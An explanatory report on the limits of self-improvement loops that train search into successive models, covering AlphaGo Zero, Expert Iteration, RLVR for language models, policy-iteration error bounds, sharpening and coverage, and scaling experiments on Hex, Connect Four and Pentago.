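# Limits of self-improvement by training search into successive models

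## How search is trained into a model, and how AlphaGo Zero did it

Many AI models give better answers when they spend more computation on a question. A chess program can try out thousands of continuations before it moves, and a language model can write fifty solutions to a maths problem and keep one that passes a check. Developers can then train the model to give the better answer without the extra computation, and repeat the process with the improved model. This loop took Go and chess programs far past the best human players, and AI companies train language models on reasoning problems in a related way. Some forecasts of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems raise their own abilities faster and faster, depend on how many times the loop can be repeated before it stops producing useful gains.

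### The parts of the loop

A model's *policy* is the answer or move it gives without search. In a game, the policy gives a probability for each legal move. A *value estimate* is the model's prediction of the outcome from a given position, which in Go is how likely the player to move is to win. *Search* is any extra computation at the time of answering, such as exploring a tree of moves and replies, sampling many answers, or reasoning at length. A *verifier* judges answers. The rules of Go are a perfect verifier because they determine the winner of any finished game. Elsewhere, the verifier must be a proof checker, a set of software tests, a human or another model, and these vary in reliability.

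In one *round*, developers search with the current model and train the next model on the results. Training a policy to produce directly what search found is *compiling* search; the literature also speaks of distilling or amortizing it. Two numbers describe how a round went. The *search advantage* is how much stronger the same model is with search than without it, and the *retained share* is the part of that advantage which the next policy shows without search. Write S for the strength of the policy, A for the search advantage and r for the retained share, and one round gives

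S(next) = S + r × A

Suppose a policy has a rating of 1,000, rises to 1,500 with search, and yields a next policy rated 1,400. The search advantage A is 500 and the retained share r is 80%. The next round starts from 1,400, and search may lift that to 1,900 or only to 1,500. Because the equation is true by definition, the main question is how A and r change from round to round.

Ratings like these come from the Elo scale, on which the difference between two players predicts their results against each other:

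P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_b − R_a)/400))

A player rated 200 points above an opponent should therefore win 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 76%, of their games. With a 400-point lead, the player should win 91%.

### One round of AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero is a Go program that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented in *Nature* in October 2017. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A position offers up to 361 moves and a game can last 300 moves, so no computer can check every line of play. Moves are not scored individually, and only the result at the end of the game shows who played better.

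In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues built AlphaGo Zero from one neural network and one search procedure. The network takes a board position and returns a list of move probabilities (the policy) and a number v (the value estimate), which runs from −1 for a sure loss to +1 for a sure win. Its weights start out random.

The search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, grows a tree of possible futures from the current position. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. A simulation walks down the tree, at every step taking the move with the highest score

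Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

where Q(a) is the average value of the positions reached so far through move a, P(a) is the network's prior probability for it, N(a) is the number of times the search has taken it, N is the total for all moves from that position, and c is a constant. When the walk arrives at a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the program averages the new v into the Q of every move along the path. Early on, the priors largely decide where the search goes. As visits pile up the second term shrinks and Q takes over. Earlier versions of AlphaGo also played quick games to the end from the new position; AlphaGo Zero relied on v alone.

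Take a position with three legal moves. The numbers are invented, with c set to 1:

| Move | Prior probability | Average value Q after search | Visits | New policy target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | +0.10 | 400 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.30 | +0.15 | 1,160 | 0.725 |
| C | 0.10 | +0.06 | 40 | 0.025 |

The network gives A twice the probability of B, but the positions after B are slightly better on average, so the search visits B more often as it goes on. Each simulation goes to the move with the highest score until the scores level out, so all three end at about 0.16. B's modest edge in Q gives it nearly three times as many visits as A. Dividing each move's visits by 1,600 gives the new target for the policy.

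For the first 30 moves of a game the program picks moves at random in proportion to their visits, so that games differ from one another; after that it plays the most visited move. It also mixes noise into the priors at the current position, so that the search sometimes tries moves to which the network gives almost no probability. When the game ends, the rules supply the winner, and every position in it gets a value target z: +1 if the player to move went on to win, −1 otherwise. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

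loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + a penalty on large weights

where π is the target from the visit counts and p the network's own probabilities. In the example the policy term stands at 1.06, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.67 if the network reproduced the target exactly.

If the player in the example loses, the value estimate for the position moves down, but the policy target still favours B. A lost game is as useful as a won one for training the policy, because the search produced an improved recommendation for every position in the game.

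Each round consisted of 25,000 such games, and training drew on the latest 500,000. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far, with both using search, and replaced it only if the new network won more than 55% of the games.

Search improves on the policy only if the value estimates inside it are accurate enough, according to Trudeau and Bowling (2023), who studied AlphaZero, the successor that also plays chess and shogi, in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*. They also note that a game yields a policy target for every move but only one noisy result from which to learn values. In a 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, the robotics researcher Eric Jang, who rebuilt AlphaGo on a sabbatical, described one way the value estimates can become inaccurate. If the program always resigns lost games, finished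 endgames drop out of the training data, the value estimates for them get worse, and a search that relies on those estimates can recommend worse moves than the policy alone. DeepMind played 10% of the games through without resignation, with the stated purpose of counting how often the program would have resigned games it could have won. Those games also keep real endings in the data.

### The two training runs of 2017

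DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice. In the first run, a network of 20 blocks of layers trained for about three days on 4.9 million games against itself, or roughly 200 batches of 25,000. After 36 hours it had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. At 72 hours it played AlphaGo Lee under the conditions of that match and won 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's AI chips while AlphaGo Lee used 48. Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement, that each round of training improved the system by only a small amount.

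The second run used a network of 40 blocks and lasted about 40 days and 29 million games. With five seconds a move, this program reached a rating of 5,185. AlphaGo Master, which had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online, stood at 4,858, and AlphaGo Lee at 3,739. The Elo formula turns the 327 points between AlphaGo Zero and Master into an 87% chance of winning, and in a match of 100 games at much slower time controls AlphaGo Zero took 89. (Anyone checking the sums will find that Silver and colleagues print the formula with *e* in place of 10. Their own statement that 200 points mean a 75% chance fits only base 10.)

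The network alone, playing its most probable move without search, had a rating of 3,055. That was only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which had beaten the European champion two years earlier using a search spread over 176 graphics processors. A single pass through a network could now do much of what had required a large search.

But search still added 2,130 rating points. Taken literally, the rating formula gives the network without search about one win in 200,000 games against itself with search. That rate is too low to measure directly, so the gap has to be estimated from results against players of intermediate strength. The gap also overstates how much search improved on the network during training, because the five seconds of thinking time used for the rating is about twelve times what was used to produce the training targets. The share of search's gain that the next network retained can't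 be calculated from these two ratings. That would require the rating of one round's program with training-length search and the rating of the next round's network without search.

Part of AlphaGo Zero's margin over AlphaGo Lee comes from a better network design. When Silver and colleagues trained different designs on identical data, the newer type of layer added more than 600 Elo, and merging the policy and value networks into one added about another 600. Further training might also still have helped when the run ended. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) calls day 40 the program's plateau, but Silver and colleagues report in *Nature* only that training continued for approximately 40 days.

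One comparison isolates the value of a training target that keeps improving. DeepMind trained the same network design on games by human experts. That network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero learned from a search that gets stronger each time the network does, whereas the human games were a fixed target.

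### Where the idea came from

Arthur Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), described a program that learned to play better than he did after only 8 or 10 hours of machine play. One of its two learning methods stored positions together with the results of searching from them. When a later search reached a stored position, the program could use the old result and, in effect, look further ahead. This is an early form of compiled search, but a stored result helps only when exactly the same position comes up again. The other method adjusted the weights in a formula for scoring positions, which can also be applied to positions the program hasn't seen before.

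Neural networks carry over far better. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) used one to build the modern loop, which they named Expert Iteration, independently of DeepMind. The "expert" is a tree search and the "apprentice" is a network. The apprentice plays games to produce positions, and the expert searches from each of them. A new apprentice trains on the expert's choices, then guides the expert in the next round.

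Their test case was Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. They used a 9-by-9 board and roughly a hundred-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's computation. They first trained a network to imitate a plain tree search of 10,000 simulations. Training on the whole distribution of visits made the network about 50 Elo stronger than training on the chosen move alone, presumably because the distribution records when a rejected move was nearly as good. After training on more data, the network played without search and won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated, so the retained share was close to 100%.

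Then they put the network inside the search. The combination won 97% of games against the plain search, although it ran at half the speed. Using the same extra time to double the number of plain simulations won only 56%. These results correspond to gains of about 600 and 40 Elo points, which is a strong argument for training search into a network instead of simply doing more search. Later in training, apprentices playing without search comfortably beat experts from earlier rounds.

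A third version came from AI safety. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano (2017) described a system that calls a "weak" policy many times to reach a more intelligent judgment, then trains the policy to reach the same judgment in one step. As the policy improves, so does the system that calls it, and the policy "chases this moving target". Christiano wanted to make a system more capable without changing what it aims at, so the extra computation could be breaking a question into parts or thinking about it for longer, without searching a game tree. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) developed this for tasks too complicated for a human to judge directly, building the training signal from solutions to easier subproblems. They describe their method as closely related to Expert Iteration.

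### The same loop for language models

To train search into a language model, researchers usually have the model write many answers to each of a large set of problems, check the answers with a verifier, and train the model to make the answers that passed more probable. They then repeat the process with the new model. When the check is automatic, as with a known numerical answer or software tests, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 5 in 100 attempts to 60 in 100, the model can usually solve in one or two attempts what used to take a search over many samples.

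Forethought sketches a more ambitious variant in which a model reasons at length, the next model is trained to give the same final answer without the intermediate steps, and the process repeats. Ordinary RLVR instead trains the long reasoning itself, and the finished model still reasons at length whenever it answers.

Both versions lack advantages that search has in Go. The rules of Go give the exact position after any move with almost no computation, and the same network can play the opponent. No program can compute the actual reply to a business proposal. Even where only the text matters, as in a proof, it is hard to tell halfway through whether an argument will work, and a search that cannot judge unfinished work has to complete every attempt.

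The number of possible moves is another obstacle. The score that steers AlphaGo Zero's search depends on revisiting the same moves often enough for the visit counts to be informative. Jang told the Dwarkesh Podcast that a line of reasoning can continue in so many ways that a search would hardly ever take the same branch twice. Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues had raised the same problem in *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) for any task with many possible choices at each step. Jang does not rule out that some kind of tree search will eventually work for language.

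Without a search at each step, the training signal is much sparser, because a single judgment covers thousands of words. Jang gives the example of two evenly matched Go programs that play 100 games of 300 moves each. One program wins 51 games because it made one better move in one game. Training on the winner's moves means imitating about 15,000 moves, only one of which contains anything new. This still works with enough games, but AlphaGo Zero's search would have supplied a target for every move.

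Answers can also be checked more reliably in some domains than in others. A proof checker can be nearly as strict as the rules of Go, but a model can reach a correct final number through faulty reasoning, and software tests can miss a bug. For essays, Forethought suggests generating many, editing them over several rounds and keeping those that score best for originality and lack of detectable errors, which makes the scorer the weak point.

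### Four quantities that decide how far the loop goes

Anthony and colleagues say the loop's speed depends on two of these quantities. The search advantage limits how much a round can improve the policy, and the retained share determines how much of that improvement the next policy gets.

The advantage from search can shrink as the policy improves. In the 2019 Hex experiments, Anthony and colleagues measured how much playing strength an 800-simulation tree search added to networks from one training run. The search added 481 Elo near the start of training, 244 about halfway through and 171 at the end. Each figure comes from a separate tournament with its own scale, so the exact ratios mean little, but the drop is far larger than the margins of error.

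Networks also don't always retain a high share of the gains from search. The Hex network matched its teacher, but when other researchers had earlier trained a network to imitate tree search on Atari games, it played much worse than the search, even with 800,000 moves to learn from. A network performs a fixed amount of computation per answer, yet it has to replace a search that called a network thousands of times. Forethought suggests that, for language models, each round might require a much larger model to absorb the gains.

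The quality of the verifier matters most on hard problems. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and the verifier wrongly passes 1% of bad answers. Of every 1,000 samples, one correct answer and about ten wrong ones get through, so the model trains mostly on wrong answers. On a problem that the model solves half the time, the same verifier lets through about one wrong answer for every hundred right ones. If pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, is close to zero, even a perfect verifier leaves almost no correct answers to train on.

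Nearly all of the computation in each round goes to search. If a game of AlphaGo Zero against itself lasted 200 moves, a batch of 25,000 games took 2 million seconds of search, or 23 days on a single machine. The first run finished a batch about every 22 minutes, which implies the equivalent of some 1,500 machines searching at once. Developers can get a larger search advantage from a longer search, but they get fewer rounds for the same money, and the 2019 Hex paper notes that a weaker, faster search can train a model better than a stronger one that is too slow.

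## Theoretical limits on repeating the loop

Mathematicians call loops like AlphaGo Zero's *policy iteration*, and they studied them long before anyone could run one on Go. *On-Line Policy Iteration with Trajectory-Driven Policy Generation* (2026) traces the method to a 1957 book by Richard Bellman. Anthony and colleagues class Expert Iteration as an approximate form of policy iteration, in which a search several moves deep finds the improvements. Theorems about policy iteration therefore apply, at least roughly, to the loop that trains search into a model.

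### Why a round helps, and how errors limit it

In the theory, a player moves from state to state and collects a reward at each step. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value of a state under a given policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state onward. The player effectively looks about 10 steps ahead with γ = 0.9 and about 100 with γ = 0.99.

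A round of exact policy iteration starts by computing the value of every state under the current policy. The new policy then picks, in each state, the move with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state. By the policy improvement theorem, the new policy is at least as good as the old one in every state, and strictly better somewhere unless the old one was already optimal. A player who makes the new choice once and then returns to the old policy can't do worse than under the old policy alone, because the old move was among the options. The same holds if the player makes the new choice twice, three times or forever. A problem with finitely many states and moves has finitely many policies, so the improvement must stop, and it stops only when the policy is optimal.

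Nobody can compute exact values for Go, so a network has to estimate them. The classic guarantee for this case is due to Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis. Scherrer and Lesner (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, state it in this form:

loss after many rounds ≤ 2γε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest error in the value estimate of any state in any round. The loss is the largest gap, in any state, between the value under optimal play and the value under the latest policy.

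The multiplier on ε is 180 for γ = 0.9 and 19,800 for γ = 0.99. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible value of a state is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 and 100 respectively. If the estimates are always accurate to within 0.1% of that maximum, the final policy's loss is guaranteed to be at most 18% of the maximum for γ = 0.9. For γ = 0.99, the bound on the loss is about 20 times the maximum, so it guarantees nothing.

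Scherrer and Lesner describe a problem in which the loss gets as large as these multipliers allow. The states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In every state above 1, the player can move down by one without penalty or incur a penalty to stay, so moving is always right. Suppose the current policy wrongly stays in state 5. This lowers the value of state 5, so moving there from state 6 looks less attractive. If the estimates also undervalue state 5 by ε and overvalue state 6 by ε, staying in state 6 looks just as good as moving. The next policy may then correct the mistake in state 5 but make one in state 6, where the penalty is slightly larger. As this repeats in higher states, the penalty climbs towards 18ε when γ = 0.9, and a player who incurs a penalty of that size at every step loses 180ε in total.

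The policies in this example never converge. When policies do converge, the bound improves by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), according to *Performance Bounds for Lambda Policy Iteration* (2007). Scherrer and Lesner get the same improvement without assuming convergence by making the player cycle through all past policies instead of using only the latest. The multipliers then fall to 18 and 198, but more rounds don't reduce them further.

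### What a deeper search changes

Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond the One-Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed policy iteration with a search h steps deep. The player finds the best sequence of h moves, counting the estimated value of the final state, and plays the first move. The improvement theorem still holds, and each exact round multiplies the remaining loss by at most γ^h. With γ = 0.9, a ten-step search cuts the loss to at most 35% of its previous value, compared with 90% for a one-step search. But each round takes more computation as the search deepens, and the computation for a full tree search grows exponentially with depth. In their tests on small grid mazes, an intermediate depth needed the fewest simulated moves in total.

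They added errors to the analysis in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Let ε again be the error in the value estimates, and let δ be the most by which the new policy can fall short of an exact search. After k rounds,

loss ≤ γ^(kh) × (starting gap) + (2γ^h ε + δ)(1 − γ^(kh)) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ^h))

More rounds shrink only the part that comes from the starting gap. With γ = 0.9 and h = 10, five rounds reduce it to half a percent of its original size. What remains is a floor, and its height depends on the two kinds of error and on the depth of the search:

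| Search depth h | Multiplier on ε, γ = 0.9 | Multiplier on δ, γ = 0.9 | Multiplier on ε, γ = 0.99 | Multiplier on δ, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 100 | 19,800 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 10.7 | 15.4 | 1,892 | 1,046 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 306 | 253 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 10 | 0 | 100 |

A deep enough search makes errors in the value estimates harmless, but the multiplier on δ never falls below 1/(1 − γ). When developers train a network to copy a search, δ includes everything the network fails to copy. A deeper search provides better training targets, but it can't make up for a network that copies them badly.

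AlphaZero's network can pick a move instantly, but Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, explains that AlphaZero still searches when it plays because approximation errors make those moves too inaccurate. He treats this search as one step of Newton's method, a procedure for solving equations in which small errors shrink faster than proportionally. A mediocre value estimate can therefore still support very good play.

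Copying only part of a search can make a policy worse. With a one-step search, a policy that moves any fraction of the way towards the improved policy is still an improvement. *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) proves that this does not always hold for deeper searches, using the example of a tightrope walker. A hesitant walker never steps onto the rope and gains nothing. A search finds that stepping on and walking confidently across earns a reward. A walker who follows each policy half of the time will sometimes step on and then hesitate, which is worse than never trying if the penalty for falling outweighs the reward for crossing. The retained share of a round can therefore be negative in principle.

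Efroni and colleagues also found that the obvious way to combine a deep search with a short evaluation of the new policy may fail to converge. They fix this by reusing the values computed inside the search tree, and suggest that AlphaGo Zero could have benefited from doing the same. But they also show that the problem shrinks as the evaluation gets longer, and AlphaGo Zero learned its values from finished games, so it may have had little to gain.

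### Perfect play on every board size

The errors discussed so far come from training. A network of a given size may also be limited in what it can represent, no matter how well it is trained.

Chess and Go can be generalized to n × n boards. Deciding who wins from an arbitrary position is then EXPTIME-complete, provided that the rules allow extremely long games (for Go, the proof uses the Japanese rules on repetition). EXPTIME is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in time 2^p(n), where p is a polynomial, and a complete problem is as hard as any in the class. Some problems in EXPTIME provably have no polynomial-time solution, so no polynomial-time program plays perfect chess on all board sizes.

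This theorem may not apply to trained networks, because developers can train a separate network for each board size, use as much computation as they like, and store the results in the weights. P/poly is the class of problems that such a family of circuits can solve when circuit size grows only polynomially with n. This raises the question of whether polynomial-size networks could play perfect chess on every board.

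If polynomial-size networks could play perfect chess on boards of any size, two theorems from around 1980 would have strange consequences for the polynomial hierarchy, a ladder of problem classes. A problem on the first level, NP, asks whether there is some x that passes a quick check. The second level asks whether there is an x such that *every* y passes, and each further level adds another alternation, as in "I have a move such that for every reply I have a move…". Karp and Lipton proved that if polynomial-size circuits can solve the problems in NP, the ladder collapses to its second level. The chess networks would cause this collapse because they could solve every problem in EXPTIME, which includes all of NP.

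Meyer's theorem shows that if polynomial-size circuits can solve every problem in EXPTIME, then EXPTIME also collapses to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Deciding who wins a chess game that can last exponentially many moves would then reduce to a question with a single alternation of quantifiers: does a small network exist whose verdicts (who wins, and in how many moves) are consistent with one another at every position? Someone could prove that White wins by giving a sceptic the network and challenging them to find a position where its verdicts conflict.

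Most complexity theorists find such a collapse implausible, but they haven't proved it impossible, and the field has moved quickly enough that their judgment deserves a little less weight than it did a year ago. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that computing the permanent of a matrix takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. This lower bound applies only to algebraic circuits, so it doesn't settle the question for neural networks. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that one of its AI systems had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve, and had published a version of the argument for the proof checker Lean. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break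 a fundamental rule of computer science?*, points out that this would not establish that P equals NP.

If the collapse doesn't happen, a polynomial-size network can't play perfectly even with a polynomial amount of search, because the two together are still a polynomial-size circuit. On large enough boards, there will always be positions where the policy errs and only a much longer search could find the right move, so a network of moderate size can never absorb the full advantage of search.

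These results describe how difficulty grows with board size, so they do not settle anything about the 19-by-19 board. No one has proved that a network of ordinary size cannot play perfect Go on that board. The hardness proofs also rely on contrived positions that encode computations and would rarely arise between sensible players. Hardness for arbitrary positions need not extend to the starting position. In Hex, deciding which player can force a win from an arbitrary position is very hard on large boards, yet a short argument proves that the first player can force a win from the empty board at every size. A program can also beat every human and every rival program while playing imperfectly in most positions.

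### Facts that computation cannot supply

The rules of Go fit on a page, and they determine the best move in every position. In principle, anyone could find it by working backwards from all possible finished games, so a loop that learns Go needs computation but no outside data.

The same is true of mathematics. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP follow from axioms that mathematicians wrote down long ago, yet the problem had been open since the late 1970s. Computation alone can produce things that are new and valuable to people.

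It can't produce the melting point of an alloy that nobody has made, unless known physics and existing data already determine it and the calculation is feasible. Information theory has a precise version of this point, the data-processing inequality. Let W be a fact about the world, Y the data that a model trained on, and Z whatever the model generates from Y without further contact with W. Then

I(W; Z) ≤ I(W; Y)

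where I is the information, in bits, that one quantity carries about another. A model can write a million pages about the alloy and train its successor on them, and the successor will know no more about the melting point than the original data implied.

A verifier with access to the world can add information, but slowly. A pass-or-fail verdict provides at most one bit, and a full bit only if both outcomes were equally likely. If an idea has a 1-in-1,000 chance of working, testing it yields about 0.011 bits on average. This hardly matters for software with automatic tests, because a computer can run millions of them, but a two-year drug trial limits how fast the loop can repeat.

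A robot can plan ahead with a learned model of how objects move, but its plans inherit that model's mistakes, as happens in many real tasks. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) gives a performance bound for this case that depends on errors in the learned model, the value estimates and the search. AlphaZero did not have this problem because, as Trudeau and Bowling note, the rules gave it a perfect model.

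### Sharpening and coverage

Several research groups have improved language models by training them on their own answers with no outside feedback, which seems to conflict with the data-processing inequality. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) resolve the conflict by arguing that the good answers were already in the model but hard to get out, and that training makes them easy to get out. They call this *sharpening*.

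In the paper's main analysis, the model judges its own answers by the probability it assigns to them. Scoring an answer is easy, but finding the highest-scoring one is NP-hard in the worst case. Picking the most likely word at each step can miss it. Suppose a model starts its answer with "The" 60% of the time and with "So" 40% of the time. The best continuation after "The" has a probability of 30%, while the best one after "So" has 90%. The word-by-word method picks "The" and gets an answer with a probability of at most 18%, while the best answer starting with "So" has 36%.

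The simplest form of sharpening draws N answers to each of many prompts, keeps the one with the highest score, and trains the model on those. It works only if the best answer turns up among the samples. *Coverage* is the amount of probability that a model already places on good answers, and Huang and colleagues measure the lack of it with a coefficient:

C = the average over prompts of 1 / (probability of the model's best answer)

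If the best answer has a probability of 0.1 on half of the prompts and 0.001 on the other half, C is (10 + 1,000)/2 = 505, and nearly all of it comes from the harder half. On a prompt where the best answer has a probability of 0.001, it takes about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once. If the probability is one in a million, it takes about 3 million samples.

Huang and colleagues prove that this cost is unavoidable in the worst case. Any method that only draws answers and looks up their probabilities needs a number of samples of at least the order of

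C × d / f²

where f is the share of prompts on which the sharpened model may fail, and d measures how many different models the method has to tell apart. Keeping the best of N comes close to this limit. In the worst case, C is as large as the number of possible answers, which grows exponentially with their length.

Some methods get around the limit. Drawing more samples for prompts that need them improves the dependence on f from 1/f² to 1/f. Accepting answers that are nearly as probable as the best one lowers the coverage requirement considerably. Reinforcement learning with a bonus for trying unfamiliar answers can replace C with a sometimes much smaller quantity that depends on how well the model generalises from one answer to another.

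The method also works on real models, to a degree. Huang and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks, drawing 50 answers per question and keeping the one the model gave the highest probability. This often beat the word-by-word method, and in a smaller set of experiments, training on the selected answers preserved some of the gain. Correct answers tend to get higher probabilities, which helps the method. In samples from the small model Phi-3.5-Mini on competition mathematics, correct answers were noticeably more probable than wrong ones.

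Sharpening trains a model toward the answer it rates highest, whether or not that answer is right. When the answer is wrong, sharpening makes the model more confidently wrong. Repeating the process doesn't help much, because a sharpened model gives its top-rated answer almost every time. Another 50 samples contain mostly copies of that answer, so searching through them gains almost nothing. More rounds need a better verifier, which is why later work measures the generation-verification gap, or how much filtering by a verifier's scores improves a model's answers.

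With an outside verifier, such as a proof checker, training can reward a correct answer that the model rated poorly, but the model still has to produce that answer at least once. Training on problems the model can solve may raise its chances on harder ones, which would give the next round better coverage. The sharpening theory doesn't capture this improvement because the original model determines its target for every round.

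How much search a model can absorb through training also depends on the kind of search. Fifty separate attempts at a problem can run in parallel, and Huang and colleagues argue that training can compress them into one. They cite other theoretical work showing that long chains of dependent steps are hard to compress this way, because a network performs only a limited number of steps in sequence before it outputs a word. This is a much bigger problem for the scheme Forethought sketches, which drops the intermediate reasoning, than for ordinary RLVR, which keeps it.

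### How far the bounds apply to actual systems

The policy iteration bounds are too loose to predict much about Go, as a rough calculation shows. If a 300-move game is treated as a problem with γ = 1 − 1/300, the bound multiplies value errors by about 179,000 for a one-step search and about 8,700 for a search 20 moves deep. Values in Go run from −1 to +1, so no policy can fall more than 2 short of optimal. Even with the deeper search, the bound rules out the worst possible play only if the network's estimates are accurate to about 0.0002 in every position and the search is copied perfectly. AlphaGo Zero's estimates were almost certainly much less accurate than that, yet it was stronger than any earlier player, human or computer.

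Programs with very shallow searches or very simple value estimates have also done well. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) studies training with one-step lookahead and no tree search, the case with the largest multipliers in the table above. It also cites a 2009 program by Veness and colleagues that reached master-level chess with a linear formula for scoring positions.

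The bounds are so loose mainly because they allow for the worst possible pattern of errors. In the example with the numbered states, the errors had to appear in exactly the right two states in every round. Real errors are more haphazard, and many fall in positions that good players never reach. *Performance Bounds for Lambda Policy Iteration* replaces the largest error with an average error, multiplied by a factor for how unevenly the training data cover the states that later policies might visit. This is closer to what developers can measure, but the factor can still be enormous, and an opponent may steer the game towards positions that the training data missed.

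Guarantees about the number of rounds are no better. For exact policy iteration, Efroni and colleagues prove an upper limit on rounds that is proportional to the number of states. For Go, that limit is more than 10^170, while AlphaGo Zero's first run took about 200 batches of games.

The theory establishes that a loop with persistent errors can stall short of perfect play, and that more rounds won't necessarily help. The averaged bounds depend only on errors in late rounds, so early mistakes stop affecting them, and switching to a larger network or a better verifier halfway through can lower the error at which the loop levels off. A plateau is therefore evidence about a particular method and network size, and developers can locate it only by running the loop.

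## Board-game experiments that vary compute and problem size

Small board games need so little compute that researchers can run the self-improvement loop hundreds of times with different amounts of it. On the smallest boards they can also compute perfect play, so when a program stops improving, they can check whether it already plays perfectly or the method has reached its limit.

### Hex on boards of seven sizes

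Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero agents with networks of varying depth and width on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Jones saved about 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them against perfect play.

For any one network size, the rating follows an S-shaped curve as training compute increases. It stays close to random play, then climbs, then levels off. Larger networks need more compute before they start to climb, but they level off at a higher rating unless the smaller network already plays perfectly. The best ratings achieved at each level of compute, across all network sizes, form a frontier. On the rising part of this frontier, using ten times as much compute adds about 500 Elo on every board size.

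One doubling of compute therefore adds 500 × log10(2), or about 150 Elo. By the Elo formula, an agent should win about 70% of its games against an opponent with half the compute. Jones rounds this to two thirds and describes a toy model that gives exactly that rate. Each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins, so a player with twice the compute wins two times out of three. Playing Hex might then resemble picking the best strategy from a pool that grows in proportion to compute. The toy model implies 400 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, less than the measured 500, and Jones says the resemblance may be a coincidence.

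Each extra row multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. Going from 3×3 to 9×9 therefore takes about 118,000 (7^6) times as much compute. Given the slope of the frontier, an agent with a fixed amount of compute falls about 420 Elo further short of perfect play with each added row.

The compute needed grows by a constant factor with each added row, and this exponential growth fits the theoretical results on how hard large boards are. The number of possible positions grows far faster. A 9×9 board has up to 3^17 (about 129 million) times as many arrangements of stones as an 8×8 board, but the agents needed only seven times as much compute, so they must have learned patterns that apply to positions they never saw.

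Because the results followed a regular pattern across board sizes, Jones could predict results on larger boards from runs on smaller ones, which needed less compute. If the factor of seven held all the way to 19×19, perfect play there would take about 280 million times the compute needed for 9×9. Nobody can check this, because no solver can compute perfect play on a board that large.

### How much the slope differs between games

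Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, ran similar experiments on Connect Four and Pentago. Pentago players try to line up five pieces, and they end each turn by rotating one quadrant of the board. The networks' hidden layers were 4 to 256 neurons wide. Neumann and Gros repeated each training run six times and rated 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents.

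They describe the results with a power law. If player a has used an amount X_a of some resource and player b an amount X_b, then

expected score of a = 1 / (1 + (X_b / X_a)^α)

So a tenfold increase in the resource adds 400α Elo. When the resource is the number of parameters in a fully trained network, α is 0.88 for Connect Four and 0.87 for Pentago. When it is training compute, spent on a network of the best size for the budget, α is 0.55 for both games. The table compares these values with those for Hex and for Oware, a seed-capturing game that Neumann and Gros also tested.

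| Game | α for compute | Elo per tenfold compute | Expected score with twice the compute | Compute increase needed for 500 Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 1.25 | 500 | 70% | 10× |
| Connect Four, Pentago | 0.55 | 220 | 59% | 190× |
| Oware | 0.37 | 148 | 56% | 2,400× |

The Oware figure is the least reliable, because the largest networks trained badly. But even the gap between Hex and Connect Four is huge when expressed as compute. Neumann and Gros don't know the cause, but suggest that it may be a difference between the games, or that Jones increased depth and width together while they changed only the width. Either way, a slope measured on one game is a poor basis for forecasting another.

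The exponents also determine the best network size for a given compute budget. Strength grows as N^0.88 with parameter count N and as C^0.55 with compute C, so the best size grows as C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.62. With ten times the compute, the best network is about 4 times larger and trains for about 2.4 times as many steps. The best agents for a given budget stopped training well before their strength had levelled off.

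By this rule, the networks of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were up to 100 times too small for the compute that DeepMind spent on them. Neumann and Gros point to the long, nearly flat ends of the two systems' training curves as a possible sign of this. They caution that Go and chess are much larger games and that DeepMind used a different type of network. A smaller network also has the advantage that it can search more positions within the time limit.

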